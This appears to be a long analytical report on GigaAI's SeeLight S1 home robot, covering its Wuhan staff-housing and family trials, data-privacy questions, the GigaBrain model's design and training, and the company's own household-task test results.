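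Other companies have been more open about their robots' limits. *机器人进家* (胡, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff of Fourier and 千寻智能 said the housework on their exhibition stands was only a demonstration and they had no plans yet to enter homes. X Square and the online platform 58.com run a home cleaning service that uses X Square's robot and costs 149 yuan for three hours. *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026) reports that a human cleaner and an engineer arrive with the robot, so customers can at least see how much help it gets. Neither account of the Wuhan demonstration mentions how many GigaAI employees were in the flat or what they were doing during those eight minutes.

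## The 100 robots for staff housing and the 100 places for families

GigaAI announced two home trials in Wuhan, and reports often merge them, probably because each involves 100 robots. In the staff-housing phase, 100 S1 robots go to housing for workers in Optics Valley's high-tech industries. In the family phase, GigaAI lends robots free to 100 ordinary Wuhan households with elderly people, children or pets. Humanoid.guide says the first robots were going to "employees' homes", which can sound like the homes of GigaAI's own staff, but tech360.tv specifies that the housing is for high-tech workers in general.

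GigaAI has not said whether the families would get another 100 robots or the same ones after the tech workers finished with them. In May the company planned to run one phase after the other, so 100 robots could have been enough. By June it had moved the family phase so much earlier that it might have needed 200.

Some outlets repeated the old timetable after it changed. On 12 June, Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid Capable Of Cooking, Mopping, Folding Clothes* still gave the start of the staff-housing phase as "later this month", although the original plan was for May.

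| Date in 2026 | Source | Staff housing | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | tech360.tv | 100 robots from later in May | Free testing as early as the first half of 2027 |
| 25 May | Humanoid.guide | 100 robots at the end of May | Free robots in the first half of 2027 |
| 7 June | 武; Shen and Du | 100 robots already testing, according to both | 100 free places in the third quarter of 2026, according to 武 |
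| 8 June | China Daily | Not mentioned | 100 robots, starting in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 12 June | Oneindia | 100 robots "later this month" | First half of 2027 |
| 15 June | 智东西 | Order for 100 robots, operating at scale from the third quarter of 2026 | Free trial not mentioned |
| 25 August | 今日热点网 | S1 at work in a named community, no number given | Free trial not mentioned |

### Had the first 100 robots moved in by June?

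武 reported after the 5 June visit that the first hundred robots had moved into the community (进驻社区) and begun testing at scale. Shen and Du also wrote that the robots had "entered household testing", but they relied on 武's agency, so their article doesn't independently confirm the claim. Neither article describes more than two robots at work or identifies who counted the hundred. The figure most likely came from GigaAI.

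Eight days later 智东西 reported that GigaAI had won an order for 100 robots in real homes and would begin operating at scale in the third quarter. The article names no buyer, but this is probably the staff-housing phase, since a free trial wouldn't require an order. The article follows the company's own account closely and contains many claims to be first in China or the world, so if 100 robots had already been working in people's flats, it would very likely have mentioned them.

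The two reports could both be right, because 武 described testing and 智东西 described operation. GigaAI may have been testing 100 robots in June and planning to start a regular service in July. Alternatively, 智东西 may have combined the size of the staff-housing order with the start date of the family trial.

The other evidence mostly suggests a slower start. China Daily spoke to two of the company's executives and did not mention any robots in staff housing. It also quoted Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei innovation center, who described the family trial as the key transition to real households, which would be odd if 100 households already had a robot. Only 16 days passed between the launch and Wu's visit, so GigaAI would have had to install about six robots a day, which is possible if each needs only a few minutes to map its new home. But none of these reports quotes a resident who lived with one,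 though a reporter in the right neighbourhood could easily have found one.

A delivery by another company is easy to mistake for GigaAI's. On 6 August the Wuhan firm 诚芯智联 delivered nearly 100 patrol robots at the Hubei innovation center, according to 第一财经's *华中地区最大规模机器人在光谷集中交付* (2026), though it handed over only 30 of them, all four-legged, that day. The firm's co-founder, Xia Ke, called it the largest single delivery of robots in central China so far. If he was right, GigaAI had not by then delivered 100 S1 robots at once. But Xia was promoting his own company, and GigaAI could have delivered its robots in small groups.

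By late August GigaAI was saying the S1 had entered a community called 光谷之寓, roughly "Optics Valley Residence", and begun working "in real home settings". The promotional text from 今日热点网 does not describe it as staff housing, but the name and location are consistent with that. The text also calls SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes, but does not give the number of robots.

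There is fairly good evidence that at least a few S1 robots were working in Optics Valley housing by early June. The evidence that all 100 were there is weak, because it is a single sentence that nobody appears to have checked. More likely than not, fewer than 100 were working in occupied flats at that point.

Staff housing is probably also easier for a robot than most family homes. Flats in one development often share a few floor plans and may have the same appliances, so a robot that has learned to open one microwave could open dozens. Engineers can reach every robot quickly, and many residents are at work during the day, so the robot has fewer people to avoid. GigaAI has not described the flats, so this may not hold for 光谷之寓. If it does, it was sensible to start there, but good results would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a flat with small children and pets.

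### When were families supposed to get robots?

In May, GigaAI's earliest date for the family phase was the first half of 2027. By early June, both 武 and China Daily were reporting the third quarter of 2026, and both had talked to people at the company. Their reports are strong evidence that GigaAI intended to start something with families in the summer.

It is less clear what was planned for the third quarter. According to 武, the team planned to provide the 100 places that quarter and open them to applications from families. Applications could have opened in the summer of 2026 and the robots arrived in 2027, in which case the May and June dates would not conflict. China Daily says the "project" would begin in the third quarter, which could also mean the recruitment. The more natural reading of both reports is that families would get robots in the third quarter, at least three months earlier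 than GigaAI had said in May.

The quarter ended on 30 September without any known delivery to a family. One possible reason is that GigaAI held back the S1 because it expected the S2, the smaller successor it had promised for the same quarter, to fit small flats better. Any delay to the S2 would then have delayed deliveries to families too. GigaAI has not said that this happened.

### How GigaAI would choose and support the families

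Zhu Zheng, the company's chief scientist, told China Daily that the company would select participants with the aim of "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures", then give them guidance on using the robot and channels for feedback.

Choosing a variety of homes is a good way to find problems, but with only 100 homes, each type of household would have few examples. Suppose GigaAI sorted applicants by whether they had elderly people, children or pets. There are seven combinations with at least one of the three, so each would have about 14 homes if they were split evenly. A fault that affects one home in 20 would not appear in a group of 14 about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). The trial could show that the robot does badly around dogs in general but might easily miss a problem with one kind of dog.

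The families' opinions would also be hard to generalise from. People who apply for a free robot are more likely than their neighbours to want one, and they may forgive more of its mistakes because they haven't paid for it. GigaAI could partly correct for this by recording what the robot does as well as asking people whether they like it.

"Guidance" could mean a leaflet or weekly visits from an engineer. With an engineer on call, a robot may work well for a family but be too expensive for the company to support in thousands of homes. Huang told China Daily that the trial would help to explore a commercial model that includes maintenance and after-sales service. GigaAI could learn a lot from counting the visits each robot needs in a month.

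### What families would agree to share

Ye Yun, who runs research and development at GigaAI, told China Daily that the company would collect data with users' informed consent while the robot performed tasks. GigaAI would use the data "solely for product research and optimization", which includes checking that functions work, finding faults and improving the robot. On its face, this rules out selling the recordings to advertisers.

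The promise still allows GigaAI many uses of the recordings, because its products include AI models. According to 智东西, the company licenses its models to other robot makers and industrial customers, and it expects data from homes and factories to improve them. "Product research" could therefore include training a model on video of somebody's kitchen and then supplying that model, but not the video, to another company.

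Data from homes is also worth money. Tech360.tv reported that in the week GigaAI launched the S1, the Shenzhen company OneRobotics announced a 45-million-yuan deal to collect data on housework, elder care and shops with its own robots. GigaAI told 智东西 that it expected to have a million hours of training data by the end of 2026. If each of the 100 family robots did two hours of chores a day for three months, they would record about 18,000 hours, less than 2% of that total. But those hours would come from 100 kitchens that trainers hadn't tidied first, so they could be worth much more to GigaAI than their share of the total.

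The S1 can record at times not covered by the phrase "while the robot performs tasks," which appears to limit the collection. It makes a three-dimensional map of the home before it does any chores, and it responds to its name, Xiaoguang, so it presumably keeps a microphone on while it waits. GigaAI has not said whether it would collect the maps or the sound. Even if it recorded only chores, those include making beds and cleaning the bathroom, so the cameras would film the most private rooms in the home.

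Consent is harder to get in a home than on a phone, because people who haven't signed the form, such as grandparents, visitors and a child's friends, may walk past the cameras. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a parent's or guardian's consent to process the personal information of a child under 14, and allows people to withdraw their consent and have their information deleted. GigaAI can delete a recording fairly easily, but it is much harder to remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The August text from 今日热点网 says only that the company strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information.

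### What GigaAI has not disclosed

China Daily noted in June that GigaAI had yet to release the full details of the family trial. These questions appear to be still open:

- How long would a family keep the robot? A weekend would show whether it can fold a shirt, but it takes months to find out whether people still use it once the novelty has gone.
- Who pays if the robot breaks a vase, floods a bathroom or scalds somebody? The answer could depend on whether the robot was faulty or a family member ignored the guidance, and only the robot's own records might settle which.
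- What would count as success? GigaAI could count completed chores, rescues by engineers or hours of housework saved. It has not published any target, so it could choose a flattering measure afterwards.
- Where would the video from homes go? The robot could process it on board and delete it, or send it to the company's servers. GigaAI has not given a storage period or said which employees could watch.
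- Could staff see through the cameras live, or steer the arms from outside? This would help when the robot gets stuck, but families should know when a stranger is looking into their kitchen.
- Could a family leave early, and what would happen to its data? GigaAI has also not said whether families could buy the robot at the end.

The length of the trial matters most for safety. If N days of use pass without a serious accident, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the daily accident rate, with 95% confidence, of

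rate = 3 / N

A hundred robots used for 30 days give 3,000 days of use (N = 3,000). Even with no serious accidents in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 1,000 days. At that rate, a family that kept its robot for a year would have a 31% chance of a serious accident. Six months without one would lower the limit to about one per 6,000 days (18,000 / 3), or a 6% chance per year. The real risk may be far lower, but a short trial could not show that.

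### What the would-be participants asked for

By 8 June, less than three weeks after the launch, the company's WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages from people eager to sign up, according to China Daily. That is over 20 messages for each place. The messages show real interest, but the total doesn't show how many families would qualify, because some senders may live outside Wuhan or have written twice. It also doesn't show what they would pay, since they were asking for a free robot.

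China Daily describes three of the messages. A working woman who looks after two children and her elderly parents was exhausted and wanted more time with the children. The 75-year-old couple who hoped for medicine reminders lived without help and struggled with cooking and cleaning. They also wanted a robot that could do chores and chat with them. A third writer had two dogs and two cats that kept making a mess, and wondered whether robots could make life more convenient.

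These fit GigaAI's categories of children, elderly people and pets so neatly that somebody may have picked them for that reason. They also call for more than the S1 was known to do reliably in June. It could heat food, but the best evidence that it could do the older couple's cooking was a company film. The project manager still listed cleaning up after pets as a skill for later. The working mother might benefit soonest, because folding clothes and clearing the table take time most days. But the robot would save her time only if she didn't have to watch it.

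The passers-by 武 interviewed were more cautious than the people who wrote in. One wanted such robots to improve people's quality of life and not be a passing novelty. A good trial would also need some families with that attitude, because they would notice sooner if the robot was more trouble than it was worth.

### The Red Star Macalline agreement

The most detailed news about SeeLight after June concerned furniture malls. The August text from 今日热点网 says that Zhu Zheng and Sun Shaoyan had "recently" visited Red Star Macalline's headquarters and agreed to work together on robots for the home. But an earlier text from the same outlet, *红星美凯龙×国内首个世界模型“独角兽”极佳视界* (2026), dates such a visit to 24 June. Both texts report that the two executives met Red Star's president, Zhu Jiagui, and describe the result in nearly the same words. There may have been a second meeting in August, but GigaAI more likely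 publicised the June meeting twice.

In June the companies planned a first pilot in one of Red Star's malls but didn't say what the robots would do there. The August version adds plans for the robots to greet and guide visitors and patrol the mall, and for SeeLight shops. The June text also mentions Red Star's wealthy customers and its business fitting out whole homes. People choosing a new kitchen are good prospects for the robot because they can plan for the room it needs to turn.

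Neither text names a mall or gives a starting date, a number of robots or a sum of money. Both use the phrase "consensus on cooperation" (合作共识), which is weaker than a contract. By contrast, the website that published the August text says Dreame, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, "formally signed" a strategic agreement with Red Star on 27 March.

Greeting shoppers would teach the S1 little about housework. It would have to move safely among strangers and understand speech in a noisy place, both useful in a home, but it would not need to pick anything up. GigaAI could learn more by having the robot make the beds and tidy the model rooms, though neither text mentions such a plan. The August text describes the malls as a stop on the way to the home, so the company does not seem to see them as a replacement for the family trial.

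### What happened after July

GigaAI launched another robot, the two-legged general-purpose humanoid Maker L01, on 21 August, according to 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026). The Red Star text followed four days later, with five weeks left in the third quarter. Its headline is about bringing general-purpose robots a step closer to the home, but the text does not mention the 100 free places or how to apply for them. That omission would have been strange if families were about to receive robots.

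That text of 25 August is the latest known company statement about the S1 in homes. No known report from July to early December 2026 describes a robot arriving at a family's home under the free trial, quotes a participant or announces a delay. The family phase had most likely not begun by early December. GigaAI publicises its meetings with a furniture chain, so it would probably publicise its first family too, though it could be running the trial quietly. It could still meet the date it gave in May, the first half of 2027.

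## How GigaAI's software turns a spoken request into movement

No published report names the model that controlled the SeeLight S1 in June 2026. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the robot runs on GigaAI's own embodied foundation model, but gave no version. Eight days later 智东西 listed the company's models, including GigaBrain-0 and GigaBrain-0.5M*, without linking any to the robot. 今日热点网's June text on the furniture-mall agreement mentions GigaBrain-0 and the S1 one after the other but doesn't connect them either.

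GigaAI released GigaBrain-0.7, the version it has described most fully, on 19 August, eleven weeks after the demonstration, according to 网易's *极佳视界发布GigaBrain-0.7，开源第一！颠覆性首创System-3+双塔体系* (2026). The S1 may have run an unfinished version of it in June, or something older. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the S1's project manager, Shang Dengke, and SeeLight's head of products, Sun Shaoyan, as co-authors. Neither co-wrote GigaAI's papers on GigaBrain-0 or GigaBrain-0.5M*. Their involvement makes GigaBrain-0.7 a likely model for later S1 robots, but it doesn't settle what ran in the flat.

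GigaBrain-0, 0.5M* and 0.7 all join a large network for images and language to a smaller one that produces movements, so the S1's software would have the same basic design with any of them. The main alternative is GigaWorld-Policy, a GigaAI model that learns to predict video and movements together. The S1 could have used this model instead, since 智东西 reports that it came first in a benchmark of household tasks.

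### Heating the chicken wings

GigaBrain-0.7 has three parts. System 2 plans, System 3 predicts and System 1 moves the robot. The names System 1 and System 2 match psychology's terms for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The following example is an illustration, because GigaAI has not published what its software produced while an S1 heated the wings.

A spoken request such as "Xiaoguang, heat the chicken wings" first has to become text. None of the three GigaBrain papers describes speech recognition, so a separate program presumably does this.

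System 2 takes that instruction and the current camera image, then generates a short description of the scene followed by the next subtask, or stage of the chore. In an example from Ye, Sun and colleagues, the instruction is to hang an item on a hanger. System 2 lists the hats and bags in view and outputs "pick up the red hat". In the kitchen, it might describe a dish of wings on the counter and a closed microwave, then output "open the microwave door".

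System 3 takes the image, the subtask and the robot's joint positions. It generates a short video of the subtask going well and keeps only the last frame, which the paper calls the subgoal image. Here the frame might show the microwave door open. System 3 also estimates how far the subtask has progressed.

System 1 receives all of this and outputs an "action chunk", a short run of movements for the arms and, where the robot has them, the head, waist and base. The gripper closes on the handle and pulls. System 1 then uses new camera images to produce the next chunk. Once the door is open, System 2 can output the next subtask, "put the dish in the microwave", and the cycle repeats until the food is on the table.

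A closed microwave looks much the same before and after heating, so a robot that used only the current image might heat the wings twice. GigaBrain-0.7 therefore blends a few earlier frames into the current one. Ye, Sun and colleagues show one run without these frames, in which the arm kept repeating the same action, and one with them, in which it moved on. These are two examples, not a measured success rate. The memory is also short, so if the wings heat for two minutes, the frames in which the robot closed the door may be gone, and the software would have to use other information, such as the microwave's display.

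Ye, Sun and colleagues report that when the robot is working, System 3 supplies a picture to aim for and System 1 produces one chunk of movement. The software does not score several possible movements and pick the best, although NetEase's statement that System 3 lets the robot rehearse and judge before acting could give that impression.

A wrong picture could still mislead the robot. If System 3 draws the door with its hinge on the wrong side, System 1 gets a goal that the real door can't reach. GigaAI made System 3 by training GigaWorld-1 further on robot recordings. It had designed GigaWorld-1, a world model, for testing robot software without a robot. In such a test, the software proposes a movement, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the two continue in turns until the task succeeds or fails. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven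 world models using 324,000 generated clips. The models whose video stayed true to the robot's movements over a long run were better test beds than those with the most realistic frames.

### Size and speed

System 2 is PaliGemma2, a Google model for images and text. It has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. System 1 combines PaliGemma2 with an "action expert" of 0.5 billion parameters that produces the movements. System 3 has 5 billion parameters. GigaAI's model page lists the downloadable model at 3.5 billion, which suggests that Systems 1 and 2 share one copy of PaliGemma2. If so, the whole system has 8.5 billion parameters and would need about 17 gigabytes of memory to store them at two bytes each.

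System 1 takes 0.22 seconds to produce a chunk. GigaAI tried a design that took 0.07 seconds, in which the action expert used only PaliGemma2's final output, but kept the slower one because it did better on real robots. In the slower design, the action expert uses the output of every PaliGemma2 layer, so it has access to both fine visual detail and the overall meaning of the scene.

These times depend on the computer, and one that fits inside a robot is weaker than one in a data centre. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GigaBrain-0*, tested a small version of their model, with 402 million parameters, on the Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots. It took 0.13 seconds per decision, while π0, a much larger model from the American company Physical Intelligence, took 1.28 seconds on the same computer.

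It is unclear whether the S1 does its computing on board, though a later agreement suggests that it does. Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026) reports that GigaBrain is to serve as the "on-device embodied brain" in a joint system with D-Robotics, which supplies computing hardware for robots. If the S1 worked this way, it could heat the wings without sending camera images out of the flat, but GigaAI would still need to receive those images to train on them.

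### How random numbers become a movement

A robot arm can often reach for something in several good ways. If a milk carton stands in front of the dish, the arm can go around it on the left or the right, and the training recordings will contain both routes. A network that learned the average of the two would drive the gripper into the carton.

GigaBrain avoids this with flow matching. The action expert starts with a random movement and corrects it in small steps until it resembles the movements in the recordings. Some random starts lead to the left of the carton, others to the right, and few to the middle.

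To train the network, GigaAI takes a recorded movement a and a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and mixes them:

m = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε

The mixing weight τ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture m is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the context c (the images, the subtask and so on). It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, which is a − ε. Training reduces the squared error

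L = ‖v(m, c, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

where v is the network's prediction.

Suppose the gripper moves 4 centimetres forward in the recording and the random number is −2. The right direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. Halfway along, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 1 centimetre. If the network predicts 5 there, it is off by 1, and training adjusts the network slightly.

In the kitchen, the network has no recording to compare with. It starts from noise, predicts a direction, adjusts the noise part of the way in that direction, and predicts again. With four equal steps and perfect predictions, the number in the example goes from −2 to −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. A real chunk contains a number for every joint at every moment, and the network corrects all of them together.

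### The progress signal

Recordings of robots at work include fumbles, such as an arm slipping off a handle, pausing and trying again. A network that copied everything would learn the fumbles too, so GigaAI labels each stretch of movement by whether it helped complete the task.

The label comes from System 3's estimate of progress, V. The software compares V at two moments within an action segment:

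A = 1 if V rises over the segment, and A = 0 if it stays the same or falls

The numbers below are invented and run from 0 (the robot has not begun to open the door) to 1 (the door is open).

| What happens | V before | V after | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on the handle | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 |
| The gripper slips off | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| The arm hangs still | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| The gripper pulls the door open | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1 |

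During task-specific training, System 1 receives the label along with the images, so it learns which movements go with progress. When the robot is working, the software supplies A = 1 to prompt System 1 for those movements. This signal doesn't detect when the gripper slips, so the robot has to recover from a slip using new camera images.

Reducing progress to 0 or 1 also loses information. A rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 0.65, and a small error in V can flip the label when little has changed.

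GigaBrain-0.5M* used an earlier form of the signal, in which V reflected the number of steps left in the task. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a laundry-folding robot whose estimate dropped when a green garment got in the way and recovered once the robot had moved it aside.

They also checked how well V put frames in the right order, using about a million frames from eight tasks. Converted to the share of frame pairs ordered correctly, the scores were about 86% for a world model that estimated only progress and about 90% for one that also predicted the coming images. This supports GigaAI's decision to have a single model do both, although a vision-language model without any image prediction scored just under 90%. The vision-language model took 0.32 seconds per frame against the world model's 0.25, so the world model's advantage over it was mostly speed.

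GigaAI also trains System 1 to work without System 3. GigaBrain-0.7's training leaves out the subgoal image half the time and, independently, the progress label 15% of the time, so System 1 gets neither in 7.5% of cases. GigaBrain-0.5M* has a faster mode that skips the world model, which could be useful on a small computer.

### Protecting the language knowledge

PaliGemma2 can connect the words "chicken wings" with a picture of them before it has controlled any robot. Training it on movements could damage that ability, because the training adjusts parameters to reduce the error in the arm's path, and some of those parameters also help to tell wings from drumsticks. After enough of this training, the robot might pick up the wrong dish even though its grasp is good.

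The adjustments follow gradients, which give the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. GigaBrain-0.7 weakens the gradients from movement training before they reach PaliGemma2:

change to PaliGemma2 = language gradient + α × movement gradient, with α between 0 and 1

If the language examples would change a parameter by +0.02 and the movement examples would change it by −0.10, the combined change at full strength is −0.08, in the direction of the movement examples. With α = 0.1, the movement examples contribute only −0.01, so the combined change is +0.01, in the direction of the language examples. GigaAI has not published its value for α. The action expert still receives the movement gradient at full strength.

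GigaBrain-0 used a stricter method, called knowledge insulation, that stops any of the movement gradient from reaching PaliGemma2. But a robot needs visual knowledge that captions rarely supply, such as exactly where the edge of a dish is. PaliGemma2 can learn this if a little of the gradient gets through.

To maintain the model's language skills, GigaAI also mixed about 272 million examples of images with text into the training, including captions, questions about where things are and questions about which part of an object can be pulled or pressed. Weakened gradients are a sensible compromise, but the GigaBrain-0.7 paper reports no experiment comparing them with a full block or with no protection, so it is unknown how much of the model's language ability they preserve.

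### What went into the training

The movement data for GigaBrain-0.7 comes to 37,257 hours, or more than four years without a break.

| Source | Hours | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 20,536 | 55% | Camera images and joint movements from 16 types of robot |
| Handheld grippers | 8,252 | 22% | People doing tasks with a gripper that carries cameras |
| World-model output | 4,153 | 11% | Generated variations on real recordings |
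| First-person human video | 2,862 | 8% | People's hands at work, seen from the wearer's viewpoint |
| Simulation | 1,454 | 4% | Virtual robots in a physics simulator |

Each source makes up for a weakness in another. Robot recordings contain exact joint movements but are slow to make. A person with a handheld gripper works faster and can go anywhere, but the recordings don't show how a robot's joints would have moved. First-person video covers more objects and rooms, but a human hand is a poor guide to what a two-fingered gripper can do. When Ye, Sun and colleagues added equal amounts of the two kinds of human data to 3,000 hours of robot data, each kind helped, and the combination helped most.

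GigaAI's Maker H01 supplied 43.8% of the real-robot frames, or about 9,000 hours if all the robots recorded at the same frame rate. Another 20% came from the Maker M01, which 周 lists as equipment for collecting robot data, not a product for customers. GigaAI also converts the handheld recordings to fit the Maker H01's gripper, then replays a sample of them on a real robot to check that it can make the movements. Nearly half of all the movement data therefore comes from the Maker H01 or has been adapted to it.

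The SeeLight S1 is not among the 16 robot types. GigaAI may have counted the S1's recordings under the Maker H01, which would fit the suspicion that the two robots share a body. It may instead have left them out, in which case GigaBrain-0.7 learned nothing directly from the S1's work in Wuhan. That would be awkward for a company that promotes learning from real homes, although recordings made in June may have come too late for a model released in August.

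The real-robot recordings last 41 seconds on average, which is long enough to pick up a dish or open a door, but the breakfast in Wuhan took almost eight minutes. To finish a whole chore, the software has to perform many such actions in sequence, so the result depends heavily on which subtask System 2 chooses next.

The recordings also have to be divided into pieces. For GigaBrain-0, software cut them wherever the gripper opened or closed, and a vision-language model described each piece with stock phrases such as "pick [object]" or "open [device]". For GigaBrain-0.7, an AI model cuts the videos and writes the descriptions, and people correct the unclear cases.

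### From GigaBrain-0 to GigaBrain-0.7

The role of the world model has changed over the series.

| Model | Published | Movement data | What the world model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaBrain-0 | 2025 | 1,182 hours of GigaAI's own robot recordings, plus public and generated data | Makes training footage |
| GigaBrain-0.5M* | February 2026 | More than 10,000 hours | Makes footage, predicts images and estimates progress |
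| GigaBrain-0.7 | August 2026 | 37,257 hours | Makes footage, predicts images and estimates progress |

For GigaBrain-0, the world model produced training footage by altering existing clips. It took a real clip of a robot folding a white shirt and made about ten versions with other colours, fabrics and lighting, while keeping the arm movements the same. It could also change the camera angle, make simulated scenes look real or replace a person's hands with robot arms. GigaAI then filtered out clips in which objects changed shape or broke the laws of physics. In GigaAI's own tests, a robot trained on 50 recordings of white garments handled coloured ones better after training on generated footage as well.

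Ye, Wang and colleagues recorded their 1,182 hours in supermarkets, hotel lobbies, homes and other settings with a total area of 3,100 square metres. The training floor at the Hubei innovation center, which contains full-size copies of shops and homes, is the same size. The paper does not name the recording site, and the match may be a coincidence. But if GigaAI recorded there, the "private residences" in its data were uninhabited replicas.

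GigaBrain-0.5M* added learning from trial runs. If a robot has only copied good demonstrations, one small error can put it in a situation that none of them covered, such as a half-dropped dish, where it is more likely to make another. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore let the robot try the task, with an expert ready to take over when it went wrong. Software removed the jerk at each handover, and GigaAI retrained the robot's controller and its world model on the results. The company could then repeat the cycle with the improved robot.

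GigaBrain-0.7 keeps this approach but divides it into two steps. First, the model learns from stored trial runs, including operators' corrections, with more weight on the stretches that went well. Then the robot goes back to work, and an operator steps in at the difficult moments. The model learns from these corrections what to do in the situations it handles badly. Unlike in GigaBrain-0.5M*, GigaAI freezes System 3 before this training, so the world model no longer learns from the trial runs.

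Generated footage fell from more than 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 hours of training data for GigaBrain-0.5M* to 4,153 of the 37,257 hours for GigaBrain-0.7, while real-robot data grew from about 4,000 hours to more than 20,000. The two papers may count generated data slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. GigaAI introduced its world models to reduce the need for slow, expensive robot recordings, but GigaBrain-0.7 relies on those recordings more than GigaBrain-0.5M* did.

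### Does the robot follow a script?

Zhu's claim that the S1 "is not completing pre-written scripts" fits the design of the GigaBrain models, which all work out each chunk of movement from the current images. A conventional factory arm replays stored positions, so it misses a dish that somebody has moved five centimetres. If the S1 ran any version of GigaBrain in June, the claim is very probably true of its movements.

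Zhu also told Shen and Du that the robot can "plan the necessary steps", but this claim is weaker. System 2 is designed to do this planning, but GigaBrain-0.7 can work without it. In part of the training, System 1 receives the correct subtask along with the overall instruction, and in the rest, System 2 has to infer the subtask. An engineer could therefore give the robot a fixed list of subtasks, from "open the fridge" to "put the dish on the table", and leave only the movements to the network. To a visitor, this would look the same as a robot that planned the steps itself. There is no evidence that GigaAI did this in Wuhan, but the published accounts don't rule it out.

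Although GigaBrain-0.7 follows no script, it does practise. After general training, it practises particular tasks on the robot that will perform them. The month of on-site training in Wuhan was probably this kind of practice. 武 reported a surprisingly large amount of it, a thousand or more runs for each step, whereas Ye, Wang and colleagues taught GigaBrain-0 to fold laundry with 300 demonstrations of the whole task. The two figures may not count the same thing.

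### Does it keep learning at home?

Zhu said the S1 can "continue learning through real-world use". This could mean that each robot improves on its own in the home where it works, or that GigaAI collects recordings from many homes, retrains the model and sends out an update.

The papers support only the second reading. They describe trial runs, human corrections and retraining in rounds, and nothing in them suggests that a robot changes its own network overnight in someone's home. GigaAI's other statements are consistent with this. 智东西 describes the S1 as part of the company's system for gathering training data. 今日热点网's August text describes a cycle in which real settings improve the model and the model returns to those settings. Gasgoo reports that GigaAI's part in the agreement with D-Robotics includes retraining on failed attempts in a virtual environment.

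Because the robots learn through updates, one robot could benefit from a mistake that another made elsewhere in the city. But a robot that drops a bowl is unlikely to do better the next day. An update could also make a robot worse at something it used to do well, and GigaAI has not said how it would check for this before releasing one.

The method also depends on people. In the last stage of training, an operator has to watch the robot and take over its arms at the right moment. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but in a family's home it would require an engineer on site or a remote connection to the robot's cameras and arms. The stage before it also uses operators' corrections, but takes them from stored trial runs, so nobody has to stand by while the model learns.

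GigaAI tested this training on packing a gift box, installing a bearing, attaching a mechanical link and fastening a cable tie. None of these is ordinary housework, and Ye, Sun and colleagues don't report trying the method in an occupied home. They promise a separate report on how their operators intervene, and list larger-scale learning from the robot's own experience as future work.

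## GigaAI's own tests on household tasks

GigaAI has not published a success rate for the SeeLight S1 on any chore. The closest measurements come from the Maker H01, GigaAI's industrial robot, which may have the same body as the S1. In the GigaBrain-0.7 paper, Ye, Sun and colleagues report tests on the H01 and on the PiPER, a cheap pair of AgileX robot arms that researchers often use for tabletop work.

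Each model usually got between 10 and 20 trials per task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, so taking nine of ten plates to the sink would count as a failure. For the main comparison, GigaAI first trained every model on demonstrations of the task, recorded on the same type of robot. The results therefore measure how well a robot does a chore it has practised, as the S1 had in the Wuhan flat.

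### Seven practised chores

| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 | GigaBrain-0.1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and washing dishes | 100% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Putting household items away | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| Preparing and heating food | 85% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Kneading play dough | 79.2% | 50% | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 51.1% | 45.6% | 34.4% |
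| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25% | 25% | 41.7% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Average | 74.1% | 45.2% | 43.2% | 32.8% |

π0.5 comes from Physical Intelligence, and GigaBrain-0.1 is an earlier GigaAI model. A fifth model, Galaxea's G0.5, averaged 8.3%.

In GigaAI's tests, GigaBrain-0.7 matched or beat rival models on every chore. It did especially well with food and dishes, which the S1 also handled in Wuhan, but it failed more than half the time at sweeping up rice and sorting cubes.

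GigaBrain-0.7's lead over π0.5 probably depends heavily on the choice of robot. On the five tasks that GigaAI ran on both robots, GigaBrain-0.7 led by 22 percentage points on the H01 and 8 on the PiPER. It had trained on about 9,000 hours of H01 recordings before the test, while π0.5 had presumably never controlled an H01 until GigaAI trained it on the demonstrations. That is a fair advantage for a company that builds both the robot and the software, but it makes the H01 results a poor guide to which model is better in general.

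GigaBrain-0.7's success also depended heavily on the robot's body. It sorted cubes successfully 95% of the time on the PiPER and 42% on the H01. If the S1's arms or cameras differ from the H01's, its success rates could be quite different.

Some of the percentages are hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. No whole number of successes in 20 or fewer trials gives 79.2%, which requires at least 24 trials. GigaBrain-0.1's 45.6% on tableware requires at least 57. Either GigaAI ran many more trials than usual on these tasks, or it gave credit for partly completed tasks. The results for food and dishes fit the rule.

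### Heating food, from set-up to score

Preparing and heating food is the task most like the breakfast in Wuhan. GigaAI collected demonstrations of the task on the H01 and trained each of the five models on them. It then had each model control the robot in a series of trials and recorded whether the robot finished the whole task.

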